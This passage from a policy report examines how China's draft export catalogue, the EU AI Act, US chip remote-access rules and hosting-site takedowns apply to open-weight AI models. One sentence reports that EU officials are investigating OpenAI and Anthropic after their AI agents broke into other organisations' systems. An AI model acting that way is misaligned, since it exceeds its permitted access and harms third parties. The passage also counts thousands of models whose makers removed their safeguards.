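The ranking test is the hardest to apply. The wording that 荣 reports does not specify whose ranking counts. Independent testers usually rank an open-weight model after its release, by which time the export has already happened, so a developer would have to guess the model's rank from its own tests. A few strong American releases could also push a Chinese model out of the top ten and so out of the restricted class.

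The table applies the tests to four models, following 荣's account of their size and rank in October.

| Model | Parameters | Test it meets | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | Size | Exempt, because the weights are already public |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | More than 2 trillion | Size | Exempt in its open version |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | More than 2 trillion | Size | Restricted, because Baidu has kept the weights private |
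| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | Ranking | Exempt, because the weights are already public |

K3 and V4 Pro count as restricted technology under the tests, but this has no practical effect because anyone may still copy them. The draft would affect Baidu more, since the company would need a licence to install ERNIE 5.0 on a foreign customer's own servers.

One test for agents covers software that can break a job into a chain of at least 20 steps and complete at least 90% of them. Another covers software that can choose correctly among 200 or more outside tools. A product like Manus might well qualify.

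### What nobody could export

The prohibited list depends more on training data and use than on model size. 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) gives two of the main entries. One is a large model trained on China's "core data", a legal category for information that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy or major public interests. The other is a high-performance agent made specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. A model trained on "important data", which is one step less sensitive than core data, would be restricted rather than prohibited.

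Another entry bans the export of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code. The ministry's reason is that such technology could harm China and everyone else if criminals or other hostile groups obtained it (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). Technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI would be restricted.

These two cyber entries come closer than anything else in the draft to the American and British worry about open weights, but it isn't clear how they apply to a general-purpose model such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which can write both attack code and spreadsheet formulas. If the ban covers any model that can produce malware, it covers most of the best open-weight models and is far stricter than the rest of the draft. If it covers only tools built for that purpose, a company could publish a general-purpose model that does the same job. The ministry's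 emphasis on openness suggests the narrower reading.

### Access without a copy

The draft does not cover most of the ways foreigners use Chinese AI. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology leaves China. When a customer in Brazil uses a restricted model through an API, an app or a website, the customer sends and receives text, but the weights do not move. The ministry also excludes online business software and small versions of a model that run on the user's own device.

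A Chinese company that installs a restricted model abroad is exporting technology and needs a licence. Licensing would be simpler if the company owned the servers, for example in an overseas cloud it runs, because it would keep control of the model file.

The American government took nearly the opposite approach in June, when its letter to Anthropic treated even API use by foreigners as an export. The Chinese approach makes more sense for a state that wants to keep a technology and still earn money from it. But it does little to prevent misuse, since someone who wants help with a cyberattack may not care where the model runs.

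The ministry's test also leaves a gap, because a Chinese company that trained a model in Malaysia and published it from there could argue that nothing had left China. Officials could reply that the methods and the engineers had come from China, and after Manus they would also have other ways to put pressure on the company.

### Publishing weights for the first time

Announcement No. 48 excludes technology that has "already" entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or other means. The ministry's explanation treats the act of open-sourcing AI technology separately, as an export that qualifies for automatic licensing. An open-weight model is therefore excluded from the controls only once its developer has uploaded it.

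The Chinese business magazine Caixin (财新网) draws the same distinction in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). It explains that the rules would not cover models companies have already open-sourced, and that future open-sourcing could receive automatic licences. The exemption would therefore protect someone who copies Kimi K3 today, but not Moonshot when it first uploads a restricted successor.

The Chinese draft would require a licence to release model weights publicly, which the American rule of January 2025 did not restrict.

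For now the licence would be easy to get, because the ministry promises that under automatic licensing companies will basically be able to export as soon as they file. Under the ordinary procedure for restricted technology, a company first asks for permission to negotiate with a foreign customer, which can take 30 working days. It then submits the signed contract, and the authorities have another 15 working days to decide. That procedure would suit open weights badly, because releasing them involves no contract or particular customer. No licence is available for models on the prohibited list.

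Even if officials grant every licence, the requirement has some value to the state, because they learn of each important release before it happens and can telephone the company if they dislike it. They could also withdraw the simplified treatment for a class of models, or all models, by revising an administrative list. China could therefore stop developers from publishing weights without a new law, by changing how it handles an application they were already making.

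Developers have little reason to escape such a rule today, because C in the escape condition is only the burden of filling in a form. If officials began refusing licences, C would rise sharply and moving abroad would become more attractive, but developers who moved would face the same risks as the founders of Manus.

### Registration and the releases since October

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they export a listed technology but do not need one of the new licences. The announcement lists three situations: transferring ownership to someone abroad, licensing technology in China for use abroad, and a change that puts the technology's owner or controller in foreign hands. The ministry can add others by notice. The third situation fits Meta's attempted acquisition of Manus, although the announcement does not mention the company.

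An exporter must give its own details and the recipient's, the destination country, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the deal. These requirements are a poor fit for an open-weight release, which anyone can download for free. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics points out in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) that the duty also applies to exports already under way but unfinished on October 16. Xu adds that export control usually does not mean a ban.

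The first releases went through quickly. On October 22 Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another leading developer, had registered and then completed open-source releases and licensing for overseas use (reprinted in 上游新闻's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*). Whatever the two companies filed, the process took no more than six days. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registration did not open a new market.

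The post is an official account meant to calm foreign customers, and it does not name the models or describe the checks. It is still good evidence about the scope of the exemption for public technology, because DeepSeek and MiniMax would have had no need to register their open-source releases if the exemption covered first publication. The authorities evidently think it doesn't, or at least the companies did not want to risk assuming it did.

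In a second case, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, nearly three weeks after the duty began and within the deadline it had set itself. China allowed the release even though the model was at the top of the open-weight rankings, exactly the kind of model the three tests are meant to cover.

The comment period closed on November 15, and by early December the ministries had not issued a final text. The delay is not unusual compared with the catalogue's previous revision, which added technology for battery materials and gallium extraction. That revision went out for comment on January 2, 2025, and Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* reports that it was completed in mid-July. At the same pace, the AI entries would become final in late April 2027. The ministries could change the tests or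 the treatment of open-source releases before then. Lawyers who took part in the drafting told Yuyuan Tantian that companies were now mainly waiting for clearer instructions on how to comply.

### What Beijing wants

In the summer of 2026 the Chinese government seemed to be considering much stricter controls. The commerce ministry asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreigners' downloads of model weights while still letting them use the services, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. It also wanted to stop Western companies from acquiring China's leading start-ups. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China.

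Companies warned that tighter controls would slow innovation and make Chinese AI harder to sell abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. The October draft has the structure the ministry was asking about in July, which controls copies but not services, plus an easy route for open-source releases. The lawyers say the draft adopted many of the companies' requests, so the industry seems to have won the argument over downloads, at least for now.

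The ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no country. It wants to prevent dangerous technology from spreading while encouraging open source. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) instead describes the draft as part of the contest with Washington and a further move to limit transfers of technology that matters for national security. The draft came less than a month after Xi Jinping visited the United States, where the two governments agreed to cut some tariffs and begin talks on AI. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator quoted by China Money Network, sees the draft as a sign of how fragile the trade truce is and thinks Washington may retaliate.

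A third explanation is that the controls are mainly about ownership. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, says in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the catalogue can keep advanced technologies from being "cherry-picked" by foreigners. The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party, so this is close to an official view, but the details of the rules support it. The registration duty mostly concerns who owns, controls or licenses a technology. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, told China Money Network that the duty could affect investments and corporate deals well beyond ordinary technology transfers. Open releases are also cleared in a few days, and a government that mainly feared what strangers might do with the weights would be unlikely to clear them so quickly.

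In July, Shen (2026) quoted Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, who thinks China may decide that open-weight models are too dangerous to release as their cyber and biological risks approach those of Anthropic's Mythos. Gradient Flow advises businesses that depend on a Chinese open-weight model to keep a second supplier ready.

Webster thinks Beijing has not decided whether to commit to open weights. In a speech in Shanghai in July, Xi called for encouraging open source, which many observers took as such a commitment. But he also called for security and controllability, and for better measures against loss of control. Chinese officials routinely insist on both development and security, and the speech does not make clear what they would do when the two conflict.

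Openness has clear benefits for the Chinese government. Free models have put Chinese technology into companies around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud services, and undercut American firms that charge high prices. Webster considers which dangers might still change the government's mind. He doubts that it fears dissidents with a downloaded model, because getting online in China involves several identity checks, developers build some political censorship into the weights, and the strongest models can need hardware worth millions of dollars.

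He takes cyberattacks on Chinese interests more seriously. When he wrote in August, American and British government testers had rated the leading Chinese models well behind American ones in offensive cyber ability, which would help explain why Beijing was relaxed. GLM-5.3 has since narrowed that gap. Chinese hospitals and power companies run software with the same kinds of flaws as software elsewhere, and an attacker abroad can now use a Chinese model against them without passing China's identity checks.

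## The EU AI Act and models withheld from Europe

The strongest open-weight models come from China and the United States, so the European Union would gain little from home-state controls like Beijing's. It relies instead on a market-access rule. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets conditions for supplying AI in the EU's 27 member countries, wherever the supplier is based. The Act does not require a licence to publish model weights, but publication brings duties, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a developer that neglects them or order it to withdraw the model.

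### How the Act applies to a foreign developer

Article 2 of the Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even if the provider has no office in Europe. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The supply must be part of a commercial activity, but it can be free. Moonshot sells access to Kimi, so its free downloads very probably count as commercial supply. A student who posts a hobby model may fall outside the Act.

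Another part of Article 2 covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output for use in the EU. If a recruiter in Delhi uses AI to rank applicants for a job in Munich, the Act applies to the recruiter. However, this part covers only finished systems, not a model on its own.

A foreign provider must usually appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps its documents and answers the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. The representative gives officials a contact but doesn't ensure that they can collect a fine. The Commission can seek to collect from a company's European bank accounts and from payments owed by its European customers. If the company has neither, the Commission would need help from a foreign court, and a Chinese court is unlikely to give it.

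### What the developer has to do

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, text-to-image or text-to-video output. Article 53 sets the basic duties for such models. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

| Duty | Closed model, up to 10²⁵ | Open-source model, up to 10²⁵ | Any model above 10²⁵ |
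|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for respecting EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Testing, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

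Providers must notify the AI Office within two weeks of their model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. They may argue that their model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Many open-weight models don't qualify for the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models. The licence must let people use, change and pass on the model freely, and the Commission rejects licences that bar commercial use or require very large users to ask for permission. Meta's Llama licence fails because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need permission, while the MIT licence on DeepSeek's R1 qualifies. Kazeeva (2026) complains in *Perspectives for Open Source AI* that the Act never precisely defines a free and open-source licence, which encourages "openish"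 releases, and that its exemptions are very narrow.

The threshold now matters for the leading Chinese models. *DeepSeek*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, predicted that one of the AI Office's first important decisions would be whether the rules apply to models such as R1. R1's base model had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The same calculation for DeepSeek V4 Pro, using the figures in the previous section, gives 9.9 × 10²⁴, 1% below the threshold. But the Act also counts later fine-tuning and the computing used to generate synthetic training data, so V4 Pro is almost certainly above the threshold and has lost the open-source relief.

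For open weights, Article 55 has most of its effect before release, while the developer can still decide not to publish. After release, the developer learns of an incident only if someone reports it.

### Downloads and modified models

It is not obvious whether a model on an American website is on the European market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count uploading a model to a public repository for direct download as one way of placing it on the market. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the guidelines are not binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A court could still decide that such an upload does not place a model on the market.

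The guidelines make an exception for a developer who clearly and unequivocally excludes the EU market, including use of the model in products meant for that market. If a European company builds the model into such a product anyway, that company becomes the model's provider and takes on a provider's duties.

A company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If a Chinese model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a German manufacturer would have to use more than 10²⁵ to modify it before becoming a provider. Fine-tuning a model with 50 billion active parameters on a billion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a thirty-thousandth of that threshold. Even a company that crossed the threshold would be responsible only for its modification.

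Almost every European business that adapts a foreign model therefore stays below the threshold. It may have duties for the product it builds, but the foreign developer remains responsible for the model. This division is reasonable because a business cannot document training it never saw. However, it leaves the heaviest duties with the party that European officials find hardest to reach, and they can't hold the model at the border until the developer fixes it. Hodge (2026) reports in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* that regulators worry about companies taking on such risks unknowingly, because software they think of simply as open source may rely heavily on Chinese AI.

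### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over model providers began on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal questions on August 24. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign developers in the EU. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had written to developers who had not published a training-data summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. A developer who does not answer gets another request and then risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs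 d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

At least one open-weight developer outside the EU has very likely received one of these letters, but nobody has named one. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that the letters went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. With that many recipients, and with the requests aimed partly at missing paperwork, it would be odd if none went to a Chinese laboratory. The Commission has refused to identify the recipients (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). By early December it had not announced a fine against any model provider or an order to withdraw any model.

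OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies under visible pressure, both keep their best models closed. In October Euronews reported that the AI Office was investigating them after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which is when OpenAI's break-in happened. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies that the Act may still apply to models they never release to the public. In November the Commission sent both companies more questions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

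In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Anthropic could carry out such an order by cutting off European customers, but Moonshot could only take down its download page.

Staffing also limits enforcement. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By the autumn, the AI Office's safety unit had about 40 people, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Campaigners also complain that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. This is less of a problem with open weights, because the AI Office can download and test a model without asking for access.

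The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU agreed in May 2026, did not change this timetable. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高雅, 2026) reports that it also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from December 2, 2026. A transition period in the original Act matters more for open weights. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 are in that group, but Kimi K3 had to comply as soon as Moonshot released it.

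### Llama's European exclusion

In July 2024 Meta told the news site Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Its main objection was to privacy law. The Irish data protection authority had just asked Meta to stop training AI on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts, and the AI Act's duties for models would not apply for another year.

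Meta carried out the decision through a clause in the models' acceptable use policy that withheld the licence for multimodal models from individuals domiciled in the EU and from companies with their principal place of business there. In the Llama 3.2 family of September 2024, the clause covered the two vision models, with 11 billion and 90 billion parameters, but not the two small text models. In April 2025 it covered both models in the first Llama 4 release, Scout and Maverick, because both could read images. Europeans could still use the text-only Llama 3.3.

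The restriction depended on where a company was based, so an American company could use Llama 4 at its Berlin branch, but a German company could not use it at its Texas branch. The clause also exempted end users, so an American business could build Llama 4 into a product and sell it to Europeans.

The clause did little to keep Europeans from getting the files. Meta required people to give their country and request access on its Hugging Face pages, and it could turn Europeans down. But other users, including the software company Unsloth, soon uploaded copies to the same site, and anyone could download those without filling out a form. Access limits had also failed for the first Llama model, which Meta gave only to approved researchers in February 2023. Within about a week, someone had put the weights on BitTorrent.

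The clause deterred companies with lawyers much more than it deterred individuals. A hobbyist in Lyon risked almost nothing by using an unlicensed copy, but a large manufacturer would not want to build a product on a model it had no right to use. Europe therefore lost much of the lawful commercial use, and the clause did little to stop people who ignore licences, including criminals.

Withholding its models from Europe probably didn't free Meta from the AI Act. The Commission's exception requires a developer to exclude the European market altogether, and Meta allowed others to sell Europeans products that contained its models. The Chinese company Tencent came closer to a full exclusion. Its licence for HunyuanVideo, an open-weight video generator from December 2024, does not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea, and forbids people to use the model or its output there, but anyone in those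 places could still download the model.

### Lawful ways round the Act

Withholding a licence is one of several ways a company can reduce its duties without breaking the law. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls such conduct "avoision", because it lies between legal avoidance and illegal evasion, and sorts it by how much of the Act a company escapes.

A company can try to stay outside the Act's scope, for example by keeping its AI abroad and sending only a human decision or an ordinary program's result into Europe. It can seek an exemption by presenting commercial work as research, or a barely usable release as open source. Or it can accept that the Act applies and aim for a category with lighter rules, perhaps by describing a tool for schools as a general-purpose model. Yew and colleagues compare this last approach to what Chrysler did when it imported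 a vehicle as a passenger car to avoid a tax, then removed the rear seats so that it counted as a light truck under environmental rules.

Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the AI Act so far and rely heavily on examples from other fields, so most of this is prediction. The open-source exemption is of little use to the developer of a leading open-weight model, because it doesn't cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer has more to gain from a low estimate of its training compute or from a licence like Tencent's.

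### Italy and the DeepSeek app

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, both as free weights under the MIT licence and through an app that ran on its own servers. On January 28 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked what personal data the app collected and whether DeepSeek stored it in China. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30 the Garante called the answer completely insufficient and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

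The order was based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. It did not mention the weights, which Italians could still download and run without sending data to China. Microsoft had also begun offering the model through its own cloud service on January 29, so Italians did not need powerful hardware to use it.

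The order made sense as privacy protection, but it would have been nearly useless against a dangerous capability.

DeepSeek was also more responsive to Italian law than its first reply had suggested. Italy's competition authority opened a separate case over the app's failure to warn clearly that it could produce false information, and closed it in early 2026 after DeepSeek promised better warnings. A company that wants Italian users for its service has a reason to comply with Italian law, even if it has no office there.

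### Free downloads and the Brussels effect

Companies often follow EU rules outside Europe. After the EU required phones to have USB-C charging ports, Apple put them on its new iPhones everywhere from 2023, rather than make a separate European model. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), she sets out five conditions for it, and free model weights only partly meet them.

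| Bradford's condition | A phone or a paid AI service | A free download |
|---|---|---|
| The market is large | Staying out means losing European sales | There are no sales to lose |
| The regulator has the capacity to enforce | The Commission can stop sales and collect fines | The developer may have no European assets |
| The rules are stricter than elsewhere | Yes | Yes |
| The target cannot move away | Customers stay in Europe, so the seller must meet European rules | Users stay, but the file reaches them anyway |
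| Separate versions are impractical or costly | One version is often cheaper | Everyone gets the same file, but a licence can exclude Europe |

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They expected EU rules to influence products elsewhere in some areas, particularly the high-risk systems of large American technology companies. That influence depends largely on how early in development a company has to make its European version different. A company can easily add a warning label for one region at the end, but a rule about training data could mean training the model twice.

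Some of the AI Act's duties, such as those on copyright, affect training. If DeepSeek filtered its data to satisfy them, users in Brazil would get the filtered model too, so an open-weight developer's compliance affects users worldwide. But this requires a developer that wants to comply, and Siegmann and Anderljung assume a company that wants to sell in Europe.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory has worldwide turnover of €200 million and no European revenue. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, and 3% of this laboratory's turnover is only €6 million, so it could be fined up to €15 million. At that compliance cost, the laboratory is better off ignoring the Act if it thinks the chance of the Commission imposing and collecting the maximum fine is below 2.7%. Excluding Europe in the licence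 costs almost nothing and removes that risk. If the same laboratory earned €20 million a year in Europe, it would have good reason to comply.

The evidence so far fits this only loosely. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all sell services in Europe, signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, while Meta refused. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (张颖, 2026) reports that about 190 organisations signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, but no Chinese model developer did. The pattern reverses for training data. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that Hugging Face, which gives its models away, published detailed summaries, while leading commercial developers gave only broad descriptions. Companies with large European revenues may fear copyright lawsuits more than they fear the AI Office.

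The EU's most promising targets are companies that publish weights and also sell something in Europe. 张颖 notes that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software under an expanded partnership with Alibaba's cloud business, so Alibaba has European revenue that the Commission could threaten. But ordering Qwen off the market would also hurt Siemens. European companies have been turning to Chinese models partly because Washington's June letter to Anthropic showed how suddenly they could lose American ones.

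## Hosting sites, cloud services and chips

To build Qwen into its software, Siemens needs a copy of the model's weights and computers that can run it. Alibaba needed a large supply of advanced chips to train it. Anyone can copy the weights for free, but a government may be able to control the chips, the servers and the website that people download them from.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if applied at the right chokepoints, and only there. Khawam advised the State Department on sanctions and export controls, according to Just Security, and now works at the Law Reform Institute. His claim is plausible for chips, which a developer needs before release, and for commercial cloud services afterwards, but much less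 so for download sites.

### Chips and rented computing

Nvidia designs most of the leading AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The finished chips are also concentrated in a few countries, according to figures that Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, collects in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (a paper with the same title as the LessWrong essay on the January 2025 rule). The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. Only 30 countries have a public cloud region that offers AI accelerators.

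American rules have restricted sales of the best accelerators to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent time on the same chips in a third country. Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this with servers in Thailand. In November 2026 the US government issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the government has considered public comments. BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through remote computing in third countries.

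Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that, since November 19, has required an exporter to get a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba is covered. The requirement still applies after the chips are sold. A Malaysian operator that bought them for local customers needs a licence before it provides "significant" computing to a Chinese customer.

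The rule regulates the export and transfer of chips according to their use, so it does not depend on treating a remote login as an export. BIS may not have the power to do that until Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act.

The United States cannot switch off chips that are already running in Johor or Bangkok. Data centres that were already providing significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions." The threat works on operators that plan to buy more American chips, but those that already have all the chips they need have less to lose, at least until their chips wear out or become outdated.

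The same document formally removed ECCN 4E091, the export classification for model weights that BIS had created in January 2025. The United States therefore no longer has a listed control on weights, although it has tightened its control on the machines used to produce them.

### How much computing the threshold allows

The rule counts computing as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly

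12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

or a few hundred of Nvidia's newer chips. About 30,000 H100s can do 10²⁶ operations in three months. At that rate, 760 would take almost ten years, and even a model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, at about 10²⁵ operations, would take a year. A developer that wants to keep up with the leading laboratories could not do it on 760 H100s.

The limit constrains efficient developers less. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the base model for R1, took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. With 760 of them, the same run would have taken about five months. This estimate excludes failed runs and earlier experiments, but the limit would probably have only delayed R1, the model that started much of the debate about Chinese open weights.

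Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. The memory of 760 H100s would hold 39 copies of Kimi K3, and each copy can serve many people at once. Moonshot could therefore keep a modest overseas service running without its hosting provider needing a licence under this part of the rule.

A company could also try to stay under the threshold by dividing its work. Training one model across several connected sites does not help, because the rule adds up computing across data centres that operate as a unified whole. Renting 700 chips from each of three unconnected operators might work, since a developer can run experiments or generate synthetic training data at each site separately. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster identify the threshold and how the rule adds up sites as key issues for industry to comment on.

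Founders might respond to the headquarters test by moving the parent company, as Manus did. But the rule also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. A company that moved its parent to Singapore would therefore still need a licence for new chips there. Beijing's new rules on outbound investment also make it harder for founders to leave.

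### Smuggled and home-made chips

By December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. A developer who bought all of them would have had enough to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek V4 Pro in under two months.

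Developers in China can also use Huawei's accelerators. These are slower, and Chinese factories cannot yet make as many as developers want, but China can build a substitute for American hardware much as Russia did for Western tankers. An essay in Just Security argues that export controls may delay China and still seriously hinder it in chipmaking equipment, but can no longer determine who leads in AI. The releases of 2026 support that view. After four years of chip controls, Chinese developers were still some months behind the best American models, and the controls may be one reason they had not fully caught up.

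A more basic problem with using chip controls to enforce release rules is that a developer uses the same hardware whether it plans to publish the weights or keep them private. An export licence could require the buyer to submit its models for review before publishing them, but Morrison Foerster lists no such condition in the November rule. The rule can currently keep Moonshot from training a model as large as it would like, but if Moonshot trains one anyway, the rule does not govern the release of the weights.

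There is also some doubt about how firmly the American government will enforce the rule. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, although BIS must issue the licences and catch violators. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

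### Malaysia withdraws an announcement

A country that wants American chips may also change its plans without a legal order. On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American export controls. Six days later, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national AI system that would run on Ascend chips, with 3,000 in place by 2026. The next day, her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei and gave no reason. Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

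No published document shows that Washington asked for the withdrawal, but the timing suggests that the warning mattered. Malaysia had a lot at stake because it was building large data centres that depended on Nvidia chips and negotiating with the United States over tariffs. In July 2025 it addressed one of Washington's main concerns by starting to require permits for exports and transshipments of American AI chips.

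In the escape condition, Malaysia's loss from exclusion (A) was high, because continued supplies from Nvidia were worth far more to it than a few thousand Huawei chips. Washington could not apply the same pressure as easily over model weights, because installing 3,000 accelerators is visible, while a Malaysian ministry or company can download a Chinese model without announcing it.

The November 2026 rule may also have weakened the incentive to cooperate. Malaysia had changed its plans and its export rules to please Washington, yet the rule made it one of five countries that newly need licences.

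### What a takedown removes

Once a developer has published the weights, most people get them from a hosting site. Hugging Face calls itself the most widely used platform for sharing machine-learning systems in its *2024 NTIA Response* (2024). By 2025 it hosted more than two million public models. Its download counts don't include downloads from Alibaba's ModelScope, developers' own servers or BitTorrent, so its share of all downloads is unknown. Hugging Face is an American company, while ModelScope is under Chinese jurisdiction. The US government has considered making hosting sites liable for the models they offer.

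People who have copies of a model can upload it again after its page is deleted. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, and a copy was soon available from another account on the same site.

Modified copies are harder to remove. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had stripped out the safeguards. One account had made 192 of them, and other people had repackaged those into 1,800 further versions. Deleting that account's uploads would leave the 1,800 in place.

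A site can find exact copies automatically by comparing hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents. But the hash changes if someone alters a single number in the file, so anyone who fine-tunes the model, or compresses it to run on a smaller computer, gets past the check without trying to. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that a model often goes through many rounds of modification and redistribution in different countries, which makes its spread hard to trace.

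Users may also move to another site. In 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the image-model site Civitai banned models made to imitate real people. By July the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 such models on Hugging Face, where users had re-uploaded them. The payment companies had power over Civitai, much as correspondent banks have over a bank in Samoa, but they had less power over volunteers who charged nothing.

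Very large models are somewhat easier to suppress because storing and sending them is expensive. At an assumed two cents a gigabyte, one download of Kimi K3 costs its host about $31, compared with 30 cents for a 15-gigabyte model. Ten thousand downloads of Kimi K3 would cost more than $300,000, which Moonshot can afford but a hobbyist cannot. BitTorrent, however, spreads the cost among the people who want the file.

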